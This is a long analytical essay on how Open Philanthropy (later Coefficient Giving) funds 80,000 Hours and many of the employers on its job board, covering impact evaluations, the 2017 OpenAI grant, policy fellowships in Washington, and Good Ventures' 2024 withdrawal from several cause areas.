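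80,000 Hours might not lose all its Open Philanthropy funding if it moved away from AI. Open Philanthropy gave $2 million over two years to the broader adviser Probably Good through another programme, according to Good Ventures' *Probably Good — General Support (2024)* (2024). But that is $1 million a year, roughly a ninth of what 80,000 Hours received for 2025. Moving further toward AI, as 80,000 Hours did in 2025, would put far less of its funding at risk than moving away. Even a fair-minded director who wasn't thinking about this might therefore examine the case for moving away less often.

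### What the funder did with flattering numbers

Open Philanthropy funded 80,000 Hours but did not accept everything it said about its own success. In 2017 it published a page saying that it found some of the documents 80,000 Hours had shared "salesy" and thought they claimed more impact than was reasonable. It also thought that 80,000 Hours understated how much the rest of the movement had contributed to people's career changes, and that many of 80,000 Hours' biggest successes had come from networking, which would be hard to repeat on a larger scale. Staff of 80,000 Hours saw the page before publication, and these criticisms stayed in.

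Open Philanthropy still thought the grant was worth making. 80,000 Hours then scored plan changes in points, with one point worth about as much as one person taking Giving What We Can's pledge to give part of their income to charity. It claimed about 1,500 points by November 2016, at an average cost of £472 each. Beckstead, who had followed the organisation for years, checked a sample of its records, talked to its chief executive and concluded that at least half of the points were meaningful.

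However, the funder then planned to ask 80,000 Hours how many points it believed it had earned during the grant. An organisation that scores itself has a reason to be generous if it knows its main donor will ask for the score.

Ajeya Cotra's check for Open Philanthropy estimated that the 2018 review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact about twofold. If the 2016 figures were inflated by as much, a point cost about £944. 80,000 Hours called the overstatement the most important mistake it found in 2019. Its staff had too readily believed they had changed the careers of people who already had ties to the movement and might have made the same moves anyway. Open Philanthropy had pointed out this fault two years earlier.

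The staff found other errors in their method. For instance, when they credited themselves with getting somebody into a good job two years early, they hadn't properly subtracted the skills the person would have gained in those two years. They spent about one full-time employee's year on two new systems, when 80,000 Hours had only about 12 staff. They also stopped accepting at face value people's claims that 80,000 Hours had changed the direction of their careers.

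The check is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not fund 80,000 Hours uncritically, and 80,000 Hours deserves credit for publishing the result. Whether Open Philanthropy influenced the advice is a separate question. The check itself shows some influence, clearly for the better, since one analyst's questions led the staff to rebuild the way they judged their own work.

Open Philanthropy kept funding 80,000 Hours after the finding. It gave another $3.5 million in February 2020 and wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before. That makes sense if Open Philanthropy had been discounting the claims by half since 2017.

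### Would 80,000 Hours criticise a donor?

Open Philanthropy has criticised 80,000 Hours in public, but that is weak evidence of whether 80,000 Hours would criticise Open Philanthropy. The closest test is how it treated another donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. He gave 80,000 Hours between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017, and his trading firm, Alameda Research, gave between £50,000 and £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. 80,000 Hours presented him on its website as a good example of earning to give and interviewed him on its podcast. After FTX collapsed and prosecutors charged him, it said that it deeply regretted featuring him so prominently, and it changed how it vets such stories.

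80,000 Hours probably praised him because he was part of the same movement and seemed to be doing what it recommends, so its staff saw no reason to look closely. His gifts probably weren't the reason, since they came to at most about 1% of everything 80,000 Hours has ever received, and many journalists and investors who received none admired him too. If familiarity made the staff look less closely at him, it could easily do the same with a donor that supplies most of the money, whose staff have sat on the board and whose research 80,000 Hours uses.

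### Growth on the funder's terms

Marketing grants come to $10.6 million, or 27% of the listed total, and 80,000 Hours could not choose to spend them on other things, such as more advisers. The first grant set aside $125,000 for marketing in the first year and about $375,000 for the second, and Open Philanthropy would release the second sum only if the first year's results were good. The grant was also meant to fund 80,000 Hours' own plans, including four new junior staff and a 30% pay rise from a low starting point.

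Some supporters doubted that later growth was worth the money. One commented under the 2023 appeal that staff numbers had risen by about 35% that year, while only one main output measure, clicks on job vacancies, had clearly improved. The staff answered that some of the new people worked on internal systems, that a manager of the advising team had left, and that people change careers one to four years after first using the service. They accepted that each new employee added less than the one before, but thought growth was still well worth its cost. They couldn't share much of the evidence because it contained personal details or came from other people's private analyses.

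Another supporter later calculated that 80,000 Hours spent $14.90 for each hour people engaged with its material in 2022 and $18.00 in 2024, a rise of about a fifth. An hour on the website is a crude measure for an organisation that also runs calls and headhunting. The video programme more than doubled the number of hours in the first part of 2025.

A donor that can easily pay for growth can make an organisation bigger than its results justify. 80,000 Hours' spending on advertising looks like an example, since it later decided that the advertising didn't attract enough of the right people. But its staff reached that conclusion through their own analysis and decided to cut marketing by about two-thirds in the same year that Open Philanthropy had given them $2.7 million for it, which suggests they weren't simply following the money. It would be much harder for 80,000 Hours to start something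 large that Coefficient Giving didn't want, because all its other donors together have given at most about $2 million a year.

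## The job board, OpenAI and the funder's grantees

The job board is the easiest place to look for signs that Coefficient Giving's money affects the advice 80,000 Hours gives, because the listings are public and staff decide on each one separately.

The board collects vacancies that other organisations have advertised. In 2024 it listed 5,498, three times as many as in 2020, and users clicked on them 961,519 times. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a position through the board that year, or one for every 39 vacancies. This count includes volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. Many people report a new job late or not at all, so 80,000 Hours thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, or about one for every 13 vacancies.

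The board also misses jobs that nobody advertises. Conor Barnes, who runs it, estimates that more than 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior hires in effective altruism are made without a public posting. Some of these may go through 80,000 Hours' headhunting service, which ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and knows of 24 placements where it made some difference. Outsiders can't see the lists of candidates the service sends to employers, so the board shows only part of what 80,000 Hours recommends.

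### How a role gets onto the board

The staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, and take suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. They include a role if it could help someone solve one of their priority problems, or build the skills and contacts to do so later. 80,000 Hours says the staff normally spend less than a minute on a role when they know the organisation and the type of role. Otherwise they take longer and sometimes ask an outside expert.

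Reviewing all the 2024 listings for a minute each would have taken about 92 hours. A quick look may be enough for a familiar employer, but then staff must be relying mostly on what they already think of that employer. This is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' position that "we endorse the role, not the organisation".

80,000 Hours admits that the board probably has too few roles at new organisations it hasn't heard of, in problem areas it knows less well, and outside the US and Britain. It asks readers to take a listing as a good sign but to conclude nothing from a job's absence. That is the right way to read the board, but someone who searches only there won't see the missing jobs. The staff also rate roles without explaining the ratings, which on some settings help decide which jobs appear first.

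### What the focus on AI changed

Before 2025, the board's page of organisations highlighted leading employers in several problem areas. After 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI, the staff changed the page to feature mainly employers working on AI, with some in biosecurity. They also began tagging the roles they thought most important.

Barnes said the board would keep listing jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but would apply a higher bar. The staff would spend less time searching for such jobs and weighing borderline cases, and would rely more on evaluators such as GiveWell. They accepted that they might miss less established employers. The board doesn't seem to have shrunk. It had 886 open vacancies at one point in 2024 and 953 at another, and it had 909 at the end of August 2026.

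Relying on GiveWell is sensible, since it studies a charity for far longer than a minute. But it makes the job board depend even more on existing reputations, and GiveWell's opinion isn't entirely independent of Coefficient Giving's, since each has people on the other's board. Barnes recommends other job boards, including those of Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, to people who are unsure how soon powerful AI will arrive. These give users a real alternative, though Probably Good has also had a large grant from Coefficient Giving.

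### How to count the funder's grantees

80,000 Hours has published a table of the organisations where people found positions through the board between 2018 and 2024. The table sorts placements by employer, so calculating the share at the funder's grantees requires checking each employer against the funder's grants. The result can vary greatly depending on what counts as funded.

The board has listed jobs at all five employers below. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show what share of the whole board the funder supports.

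| Employer | Tie to the funder | Could it operate without the funder? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million grant in 2017 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Early investment by Moskovitz, the funder's main donor | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy | It is the funder | No |
| AE Studio | None known | Yes, because its software business pays for its alignment research |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology | None known | Yes, because it is a government agency |

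One of the five employers has received a grant from the funder. Three have some tie to it if we count an investment and the funder's own vacancies. Apart from the funder itself, none would be in trouble if the funder disappeared. A critic could therefore honestly put the share of employers connected to the funder at 60%, and a defender could put it at 20%.

A careful count would use both the strictest and the loosest of these definitions, and would include placements as well as employers. If four grantees each hired three people through the board and six other employers each hired one, grantees would make up 40% of the employers but account for 67% of the placements. The date of each grant also matters, because a grant made years after somebody took a job can't have influenced the decision to list it.

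### Influence, agreement or familiarity

If the count showed that Coefficient Giving funds most of the nonprofits on the board, that could be because the staff favour their donor's grantees. It could also be because they agree with the funder about which organisations do good work, or because they mostly list employers they know and know the funder's grantees best.

The most direct evidence is for familiarity. In 2019 someone about to join the staff wrote, in a personal capacity, that 80,000 Hours would rarely miss an opening at an effective altruism organisation but never heard about many great jobs elsewhere. Jobs at the movement's own organisations were therefore more likely to appear on the board and in advice, even where a less familiar employer offered more impact. In its review for that year, 80,000 Hours listed as one of its mistakes not making it clear enough that high-impact jobs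 exist outside the movement.

Even if the job board's staff choose organisations because they are familiar, the funder could still influence the board. Grants pay for employees, publications and conference travel, all of which make an organisation better known. The funder could therefore shape the board by deciding which organisations grow large enough for the staff to notice, even if nobody on the staff ever thought about pleasing it.

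The explanations predict different behaviour in cases where the funder and a good employer part ways.

| Case | If the staff favour the funder's grantees | If the staff share the funder's judgement | If the staff list whom they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader suggests a good employer that the funder turned down | They leave it out | They often leave it out, but can say what is wrong with it | They add it |
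| The funder drops a grantee for lack of money | They list it less | They keep listing it | They keep listing it |
| A grantee behaves badly | They keep listing it | They list it less | They keep listing it until somebody complains |

80,000 Hours could test this with little effort. Suppose an outside panel that doesn't know who funds whom picks 100 good AI safety employers, of which 60 have the funder's money and 40 don't. The board lists 54 of the 60 (90%) but only 20 of the 40 (50%). Someone then submits the 20 missing unfunded employers through the board's public form. If the staff add 18 of them, the problem was that they didn't know these employers, and they can fix it by checking more vacancy pages. If they add only two, they either disagree with the panel or are reluctant to list employers that the funder doesn't support. To find out which, they could rate the same jobs again with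 the employers' names removed.

The job board's AE Studio listings are a small piece of evidence against favouritism. In August 2026 the board listed two alignment jobs there, although the company pays for that work out of its own business. But one such example can't rule out a mild preference, and it doesn't show how the board treats an employer that asked the funder for money and was refused.

### The demand to drop OpenAI

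In May 2024 several safety researchers left OpenAI, a former grantee, and some of them said they no longer trusted the company. In July, Raemon (2024) argued in a post on the movement's forum, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, that the board's staff should stop sending people to OpenAI.

Raemon listed several reasons to distrust OpenAI. It had promised 20% of the computing power it then had to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, but provided far less and disbanded the team when one of its leaders left. It had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. A former board member, Helen Toner, said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly misled the board.

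Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but argued that they would need unusual skill to keep their own priorities inside the company, and that a job board can't select for that skill. Raemon had no objection to 80,000 Hours' long article on working at AI companies, because an article can discuss the dangers, whereas a listing mostly sends people to apply.

Barnes replied within two hours and agreed with much of this, including that OpenAI had been manipulative. But Barnes said the board doesn't endorse organisations, and the staff had already tightened the OpenAI listings about a month earlier, dropping roles only loosely related to safety and keeping those in information security and direct safety work. The argument for the security jobs was that even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and the world is better off if it succeeds. Barnes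 thought the safety jobs were worth doing even if the company gave that work less weight than building more capable models.

Raemon chose not to press the point about security but asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI used the word "alignment" for a job that mainly improved its products. One advertisement for an alignment researcher was aimed at people who wanted to push the limits of what language models can do. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that it was mostly a capabilities job.

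Barnes answered that the staff already left out some roles labelled as safety work because they doubted the label. They increasingly judged the team instead of the individual advertisement, and Barnes didn't expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Barnes would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to put less emphasis on safety.

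Raemon objected that OpenAI had already broken a written promise about computing power, so its descriptions deserved less trust. This seems right and is the strongest point in the exchange. Barnes's test at least doesn't rely on the company's word, because anyone can check whether research has appeared. But a team could pass by publishing useful papers that OpenAI ignores, and a year is a long time for a new recruit to wait.

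Two commenters elsewhere in the discussion disagreed about what happens to recruits, though neither had figures. One thought that people who took jobs expecting to do alignment research had almost never been moved off it against their will. The other had heard of heavy pressure on safety staff to make their work useful for products.

Critics had a stronger argument when they said that users treat a listing as an endorsement, whatever the staff intend. 80,000 Hours introduces the board with the words "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". An organiser of AI safety groups threatened to stop recommending 80,000 Hours until the listings carried a warning. Barnes conceded that implied endorsement could be a problem and admitted neglecting the brief disclaimer on the OpenAI listings.

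The warnings have since become much blunter. By March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board page for OpenAI listed 30 roles, all in safety, policy or security. The page raised concerns about the company's record and said that 80,000 Hours did "not recommend almost any roles at OAI". Anyone with an offer could contact 80,000 Hours for advice. Oddly, the page also linked to announcements of OpenAI's products, including an image generator.

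The board applies the same limit to Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page listed 38 roles in safety, policy and security. On that page, 80,000 Hours accused all the leading AI companies of rushing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our future". It told readers to take a safety job at one only if they had a confident case for its impact and had discussed it with others.

So 80,000 Hours did act on complaints about a former grantee. This counts against the idea that its staff protect whoever the funder has supported, but only weakly, because the three-year grant to OpenAI began in 2017 and the funder had little left to lose. Anthropic is a better test, since the funder's main donor invested in it. The warning on Anthropic's listings is severe, but the board still lists 38 vacancies below it. That warning criticises the industry, while the OpenAI warning criticised OpenAI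 by name, but this may just reflect the two companies' records. Raemon also thought the case against listing Anthropic was less clear.

### The 2017 grant

The funder gave OpenAI money and also took a role in overseeing it. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. This was far more than it had given any other group working on AI risk. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, oversee safety and governance work with one other board member, and visit about once a week.

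Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from this influence than from the research the money paid for. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It also hoped for "improved career options for leading thinkers" who wanted to work on safety. So part of the purpose was to help create the kind of job that 80,000 Hours would later list.

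The grant page also described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". Seven years later, many people in the movement thought those leaders had broken their promises about safety. The funder was best placed to judge, but its impression of shared values was a poor guide to how the company would behave.

At the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela have since married, and she and Dario later co-founded Anthropic.

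These ties gave the person taking the board seat a close personal stake in getting on with one of the grantee's leading researchers, which is a conflict of interest by any ordinary standard. They don't show that the grant was a mistake or that anyone acted improperly in what was then a tiny field. The funder had published the ties, so readers could weigh the conflict.

They would probably not have had the chance five months later. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the funder generally stopped publishing such relationships in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that mattered to the basic case for a grant. Staff who investigate grants must still report relationships internally, and whoever approves a grant must consider them first.

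Open Philanthropy gave privacy as one reason for the change, which is fair, since public disclosures can reveal whom staff live with. It also argued that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would make it miss some of its best opportunities. But internal reporting protects only the funder's own decisions. A job-seeker can look up whether Coefficient Giving has funded an employer, but not whether the person who recommended the grant is a friend of the employer's director.

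On the grant page, Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of an organisation's money, but was comfortable funding OpenAI because it had other substantial income. By that standard, Open Philanthropy should have been much less comfortable funding 80,000 Hours later on.

### Fellows in Washington

A count by employer would also miss jobs in which the funder pays the worker rather than the organisation. For example, Open Philanthropy advertised a technology policy fellowship in Washington that would train people and help match them with a government office, a congressional office or a think tank. The placements, mainly for work on AI and biotechnology, were open to beginners and mid-career applicants. They would start in 2022, last six or twelve months and be fully funded. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $2,869,940 for the programme.

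A newer nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, runs a similar scheme with placements of one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy was its first funder and that its fellows have gone to Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department and think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, shows $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about 39% of the $30 million in grants it lists.

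The true share could be higher, because most of the rest came through organisations such as the National Philanthropic Trust, which manage money for donors without necessarily naming them. But Horizon appears to have more than one large source of money, since $7.5 million came through that trust alone in 2024.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, according to a summary in Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or something closely related. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

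The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work in the federal government or on Capitol Hill. Critics still saw a conflict of interest, and feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention toward distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

Lazzaro wrote that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" overstates it, because the funder had put its name on the fellowship and advertised for applicants on its website. But voters may well not have known who was paying a particular senator's adviser, and advertising the programme openly doesn't fix that. The fear that Congress would be distracted also fits Blumenthal's case badly, since a licensing requirement would restrict the companies directly.

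The best case for the fellowships is that Congress has too few people who understand the technology. The Chronicle noted that policymakers had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy before AI. A fellow's employer can also ignore the fellow's advice, as a senator can with any staff member. But an office that lacks expertise will rely heavily on a fellow who has it, and a single funder has helped choose the fellows.

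The fellowships extend the links between career adviser, funder and employer into government. 80,000 Hours recommends policy careers, and its job board's help page links to a database of US policy fellowships. A reader might follow that link, win a place that Coefficient Giving pays for and end up in a Senate office. In a table of employers, this would look like a government job with no connection to the funder. Politico's findings, as Lazzaro reports them, don't include how many of the fellows had used career advice, so it is unclear how common this route is.

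### What job-seekers learn about the money

80,000 Hours names its main donor on its website's donor page, but job seekers are unlikely to visit it. In August 2026, the job board's front page referred to its funding only through an "Our donors" link at the bottom, among several dozen other links.

The board's long FAQ covers how staff choose roles, why they list controversial employers and how the sorting formulas work, but doesn't mention that 80,000 Hours' main donor funds some of the employers. On its OpenAI page, 80,000 Hours raises concerns about the company but doesn't mention the 2017 grant, and its Anthropic page doesn't mention Moskovitz's investment. The board has also advertised jobs at Open Philanthropy, as 80,000 Hours announced on LinkedIn in 2024.

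One-to-one calls matter more, because an adviser makes personal recommendations and introductions. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours describes these calls without saying whether advisers tell people who funds the employers they suggest. Some may well do so, especially if asked, but a student who doesn't know about the funding connection has no reason to ask.

80,000 Hours could easily add a label to each listing. Its page for AE Studio already explains where the money for the company's alignment research comes from, and the data behind the page includes a blank disclaimer field that could hold a line such as "Our largest donor also funds this employer." The publication Transformer made this kind of disclosure about the same funder.

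If most AI safety nonprofits got a label, users would soon ignore it, and some might wrongly read it as a warning about the quality of the work. A more useful label would give the rough share of the employer's income that comes from the funder, since someone choosing between two offers has good reason to care whether one of the jobs would disappear if a single donor stopped giving. It would also let outsiders measure how many of the board's jobs depend on the funder.

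## The 2024 withdrawal by Good Ventures and the search for other money

Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours and the employers on the 80,000 Hours job board, and also pays for most of the movement's shared institutions. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) estimated how much it pays. Meta Charity Funders, a group of smaller donors, commissioned the study to learn which parts of the movement had too much money and which had too little.

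CEARCH counted "meta" spending, which helps other people do good instead of doing it directly. This includes career advice, training, student groups, conferences, fundraising for effective charities and research into which causes matter most. Meta spending was $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy supplied $299 million of the three-year total of $419 million, or 71%. It also gave money to the next two largest funders, GiveWell, which supplied $41 million, and EA Funds.

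CEARCH left out FTX, the movement's second large source of money until it collapsed in November 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate was still reclaiming grants, so CEARCH considered them more like loans. Leaving them out is sensible for measuring what organisations got to keep, but many had presumably made plans around the FTX money, so the boom and bust they experienced was bigger than these figures show.

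CEARCH classified $121 million of the total as "talent", the category that covers career advice, and $106 million of that went to longtermist causes. That left about $5 million a year for helping people into all other high-impact careers, roughly half of what 80,000 Hours alone spent in 2024.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In *An update from Good Ventures*, posted on the movement's forum on 14 June 2024, Alexander Berger announced that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was leaving a handful of areas. Good Ventures said these made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had expanded quickly, and every new cause took up its leaders' time and energy. It stressed that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff. It accepted that it was very likely "leaving significant opportunities for impact on the table" and hoped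 other donors would fund some of them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, later estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. If so, 5% was at most $30 million, which is a small cut for Good Ventures but could easily be most of the money in a field as small as shrimp welfare.

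Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas, so people pieced one together from what grantees and staff reported.

| Area | Change in 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed insects and shrimp | Good Ventures left | Another donor, the Navigation Fund, promised to support one organisation's insect work through 2026 |
| Wild animals | Good Ventures left | Some projects had no secure funding |
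| Digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally) | Good Ventures declined to fund it | It reopened the area in October 2025 |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Good Ventures ruled out some kinds | It agreed to consider more in October 2025, case by case |
| Building the "rationality" community around LessWrong | Good Ventures ruled it out | Lightcone appealed to the public for money |

Rethink Priorities was one of the organisations most exposed. A contributor to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* wrote that funding from the areas Good Ventures left had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months, including its research on shrimp and farmed insects. The contributor thought the organisation had also lost significant funding for work on digital minds, but called this estimate speculative.

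Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. One forum member argued that an apology was not enough, and that a dominant funder should withdraw slowly because it has encouraged people to build organisations that only it can pay for. The member compared this to the rule that American employers have to give more notice of mass layoffs than of smaller ones.

### Reputation, or bandwidth

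Habryka gave his explanation in a 2025 podcast, Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He said that in 2023 or early 2024 Dustin Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation, which severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said projects then had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

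The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written reply, which the hosts read out at the end. Habryka also has a stake, since Lightcone had lost its funding, and he has said he thinks Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world is bad.

His claim about what Good Ventures excluded is well supported. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes an appeal to donors in which Lightcone said that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for a project that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of its work. This meant that Good Ventures stopped paying for Lightcone's forums, where many AI safety researchers publish, even though AI safety remained one of its priorities.

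Moskovitz largely confirmed this on the movement's forum. He wrote that he had tried to make finer distinctions but couldn't know every grantee, and that he had disagreed with the results too often to trust anyone else's judgement by default, including Open Philanthropy's. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it did more good than harm.

But he objected to people reducing his reasons to public relations. He said that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were also scarcer than money. He had long thought about insect welfare without being convinced, and preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over. He was also tired of discovering that he had paid for a platform for people he loathed.

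Moskovitz's best example was Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many locals disliked Moskovitz for supporting Boudin, although he hadn't voted for Boudin. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years. A public clarification hardly helped. For the same reason, Moskovitz had dropped the idea of giving an independent body a lump sum to distribute, since critics would still blame him for whatever it funded.

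In the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one commenter collected such remarks and argued that the phrase "concerned about his reputation" leaves out important detail, mostly in ways that make Moskovitz look bad. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline and was uncomfortable with its implications.

Both have a point, and the difference matters to anyone planning around this money. A donor who wants to avoid embarrassment will probably withdraw from more areas whenever the press turns hostile, while one who isn't convinced may change his mind. The reopening of funding for digital minds after 16 months fits lack of conviction somewhat better, though the subject may just have become more respectable.

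### The case for letting donors choose

Tuna and Moskovitz are giving away their own money, and few of their critics dispute that they have the right to refuse a cause they don't believe in. Moskovitz deferred to Open Philanthropy's staff for years before deciding he was funding too much that he couldn't defend. If one grant created a duty to keep giving, donors would be foolish to try anything unusual. One forum member, initially dismayed by the withdrawal, came to think it healthier for people who wholeheartedly believe in a project to support it.

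Under a forum post by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, one commenter accepted that donors may follow their values but argued that a funder this dominant should be open about what it won't support. Somebody about to leave a well-paid job to work on a neglected problem needs to know if the main funder has ruled it out, because they might do better to keep the job and donate.

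Moskovitz instead chose to explain less, saying that explanations gave people more to attack and describing the attitude he met as "give an inch, fight a mile". It is hard to blame him, since he had spent hours answering strangers who mostly wanted to argue. Still, a bare list of the areas Good Ventures would no longer fund would have given job-seekers most of what they needed. It would also have started arguments about the boundaries, which he particularly wanted to avoid, but without it people had to discover those boundaries by applying.

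### What it meant for advisers and advisees

The withdrawal didn't affect 80,000 Hours' main work, because Good Ventures kept funding AI safety and Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours a large grant four months later. However, it became harder to recommend work in the areas Good Ventures had stopped funding. An adviser could still honestly tell a biologist that insect welfare was neglected and important, but would have to add that the main funder had left and that its partial replacement had committed only until 2026.

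80,000 Hours kept digital minds on its list of pressing problems after Good Ventures had declined to fund the subject, and ranked it above factory farming in 2025. This is mild evidence that the list does not simply follow the main donor's wishes. However, Open Philanthropy's staff, who decide on 80,000 Hours' grants, had wanted to explore digital minds themselves, so 80,000 Hours was disagreeing with the donor but not with them.

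Funding can disappear and return in a fraction of the time a doctorate takes, which makes it hard to plan a career around a funder's changing priorities. A student who abandoned digital minds in the summer of 2024 because the money had gone would have found it available again by the autumn of 2025, according to *EA Organization Updates October 2025* (2025).

Right-of-centre AI policy was the most disputed case. Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work even slightly to the right. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had ruled out only some kinds of advocacy and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors. He thought people should hardly change their plans, because millions of dollars were available but good proposals were scarce. Open Philanthropy had also supported immigration research at the Niskanen Center, a think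 tank with libertarian roots, and a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union.

Habryka answered that Muehlhauser didn't meet most of the people who could do this work, partly because of the funder's own choices. This objection is serious because if conservatives expect a refusal, they won't apply or take jobs in the field, and the funder will see a shortage of good proposals whether or not its bar is fair. Comparing the number and quality of applications before and after October 2025, when Good Ventures relaxed its position, would help show who was right.

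Some weak evidence suggests that people censored themselves. Habryka guessed that publicly criticising Moskovitz could cost an organisation a grant. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect and promised to try to reduce it, but he was relying on Habryka's impression of how people felt. One commenter wouldn't reveal their sources because they wanted to keep their account anonymous.

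On the other side, Muehlhauser posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. Habryka noticed that some were journalists at a publication the funder had never paid, and Muehlhauser corrected the error. The remaining examples show that grantees can criticise AI companies, but criticising the donor is riskier. Habryka criticised the donor repeatedly, after his organisation had already lost most of what it could lose. As with the 2021 paper that some of Cremer's colleagues tried to stop, there is more evidence that people feared punishment than that anyone was punished.

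### Who pays the rival advisers

One remedy is for advisers with other priorities to compete with 80,000 Hours. The organisation has encouraged this, and someone who helped set up Probably Good called the help from 80,000 Hours staff "incredible". Probably Good advises a broad audience, mainly students. High Impact Medicine works with doctors, and High Impact Professionals with people in mid-career.

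All three get money from Open Philanthropy, which also funds 80,000 Hours. In 2022, Open Philanthropy started a separate programme for people who want to help humans and animals through their donations or careers. By March 2025, it had committed $28 million through the programme, but only about 13%, or $3.6 million, was for careers work. Its October 2024 grant to 80,000 Hours was nearly twice the amount for careers work.

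By March 2026, Coefficient Giving had raised the programme's total to over 60 grants and $30 million. The grants went to careers work, research, new charities and fundraising for charities. The new careers grantees included Effective Thesis, which helps students choose useful research topics, and Impactful Policy Careers, which is for people seeking jobs in European Union government. The programme's 2026 budget was nearly three times its usual size, and it invited applications from careers organisations.

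These grants are evidence against the suspicion that the funder wants only one kind of advice, since its global health staff are paying for advisers who are willing to steer students away from AI. But according to Open Philanthropy, most grantees in the programme would probably have to shrink or close without its support. Its staff generally provide no more than half the budget of established fundraising groups, which can find other donors, but they doubted that careers organisations could raise much outside the movement. So if Good Ventures stopped giving, 80,000 Hours and its main rivals would all be in financial trouble at the same time.

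The obvious alternatives, Meta Charity Funders and the EA Infrastructure Fund, tend to give less money for shorter periods. The Infrastructure Fund also belongs to EA Funds, which has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. CEARCH concluded that the Infrastructure Fund hadn't been running smoothly, though Meta Charity Funders, a fellow funder, commissioned the study.

Some donors have left 80,000 Hours because of its priorities. One commenter on CEARCH's findings said that they and their wife were among its largest donors from 2014 to 2018, but that they no longer considered giving to it because they thought it pushed people out of valuable work in other fields. The commenter described an invented "Bob", who leaves a job where he does a lot of good to take an AI job that suits him less, and can't quite say how his new work helps. They said they had met many more people like Bob in recent years.

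An analyst of the EA Survey gave figures that suggest otherwise. Of the people whom 80,000 Hours had brought into the movement, 28.6% gave global poverty the highest possible rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. The figures are from 2022, before 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, and they measure opinions rather than jobs, so they can't show how many Bobs there are.

The former donor also predicted that if 80,000 Hours employees lost faith in the importance of AI, they would leave and the organisation would carry on as before. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation did revise its rankings. She said it was a good question whether it was set up to make so large a change, and that she wanted to think about it more.

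### Other people's money

The other remedy is more donors, and Coefficient Giving has been looking for them. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50%. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 20% of that, up from roughly 15% the year before. The team that works with these donors grew from two people to ten.

The employers that 80,000 Hours recommends may still have become more dependent on Coefficient Giving, whose grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million in the same year. Unless other funders' grants grew as fast, it now pays for a larger share of the field.

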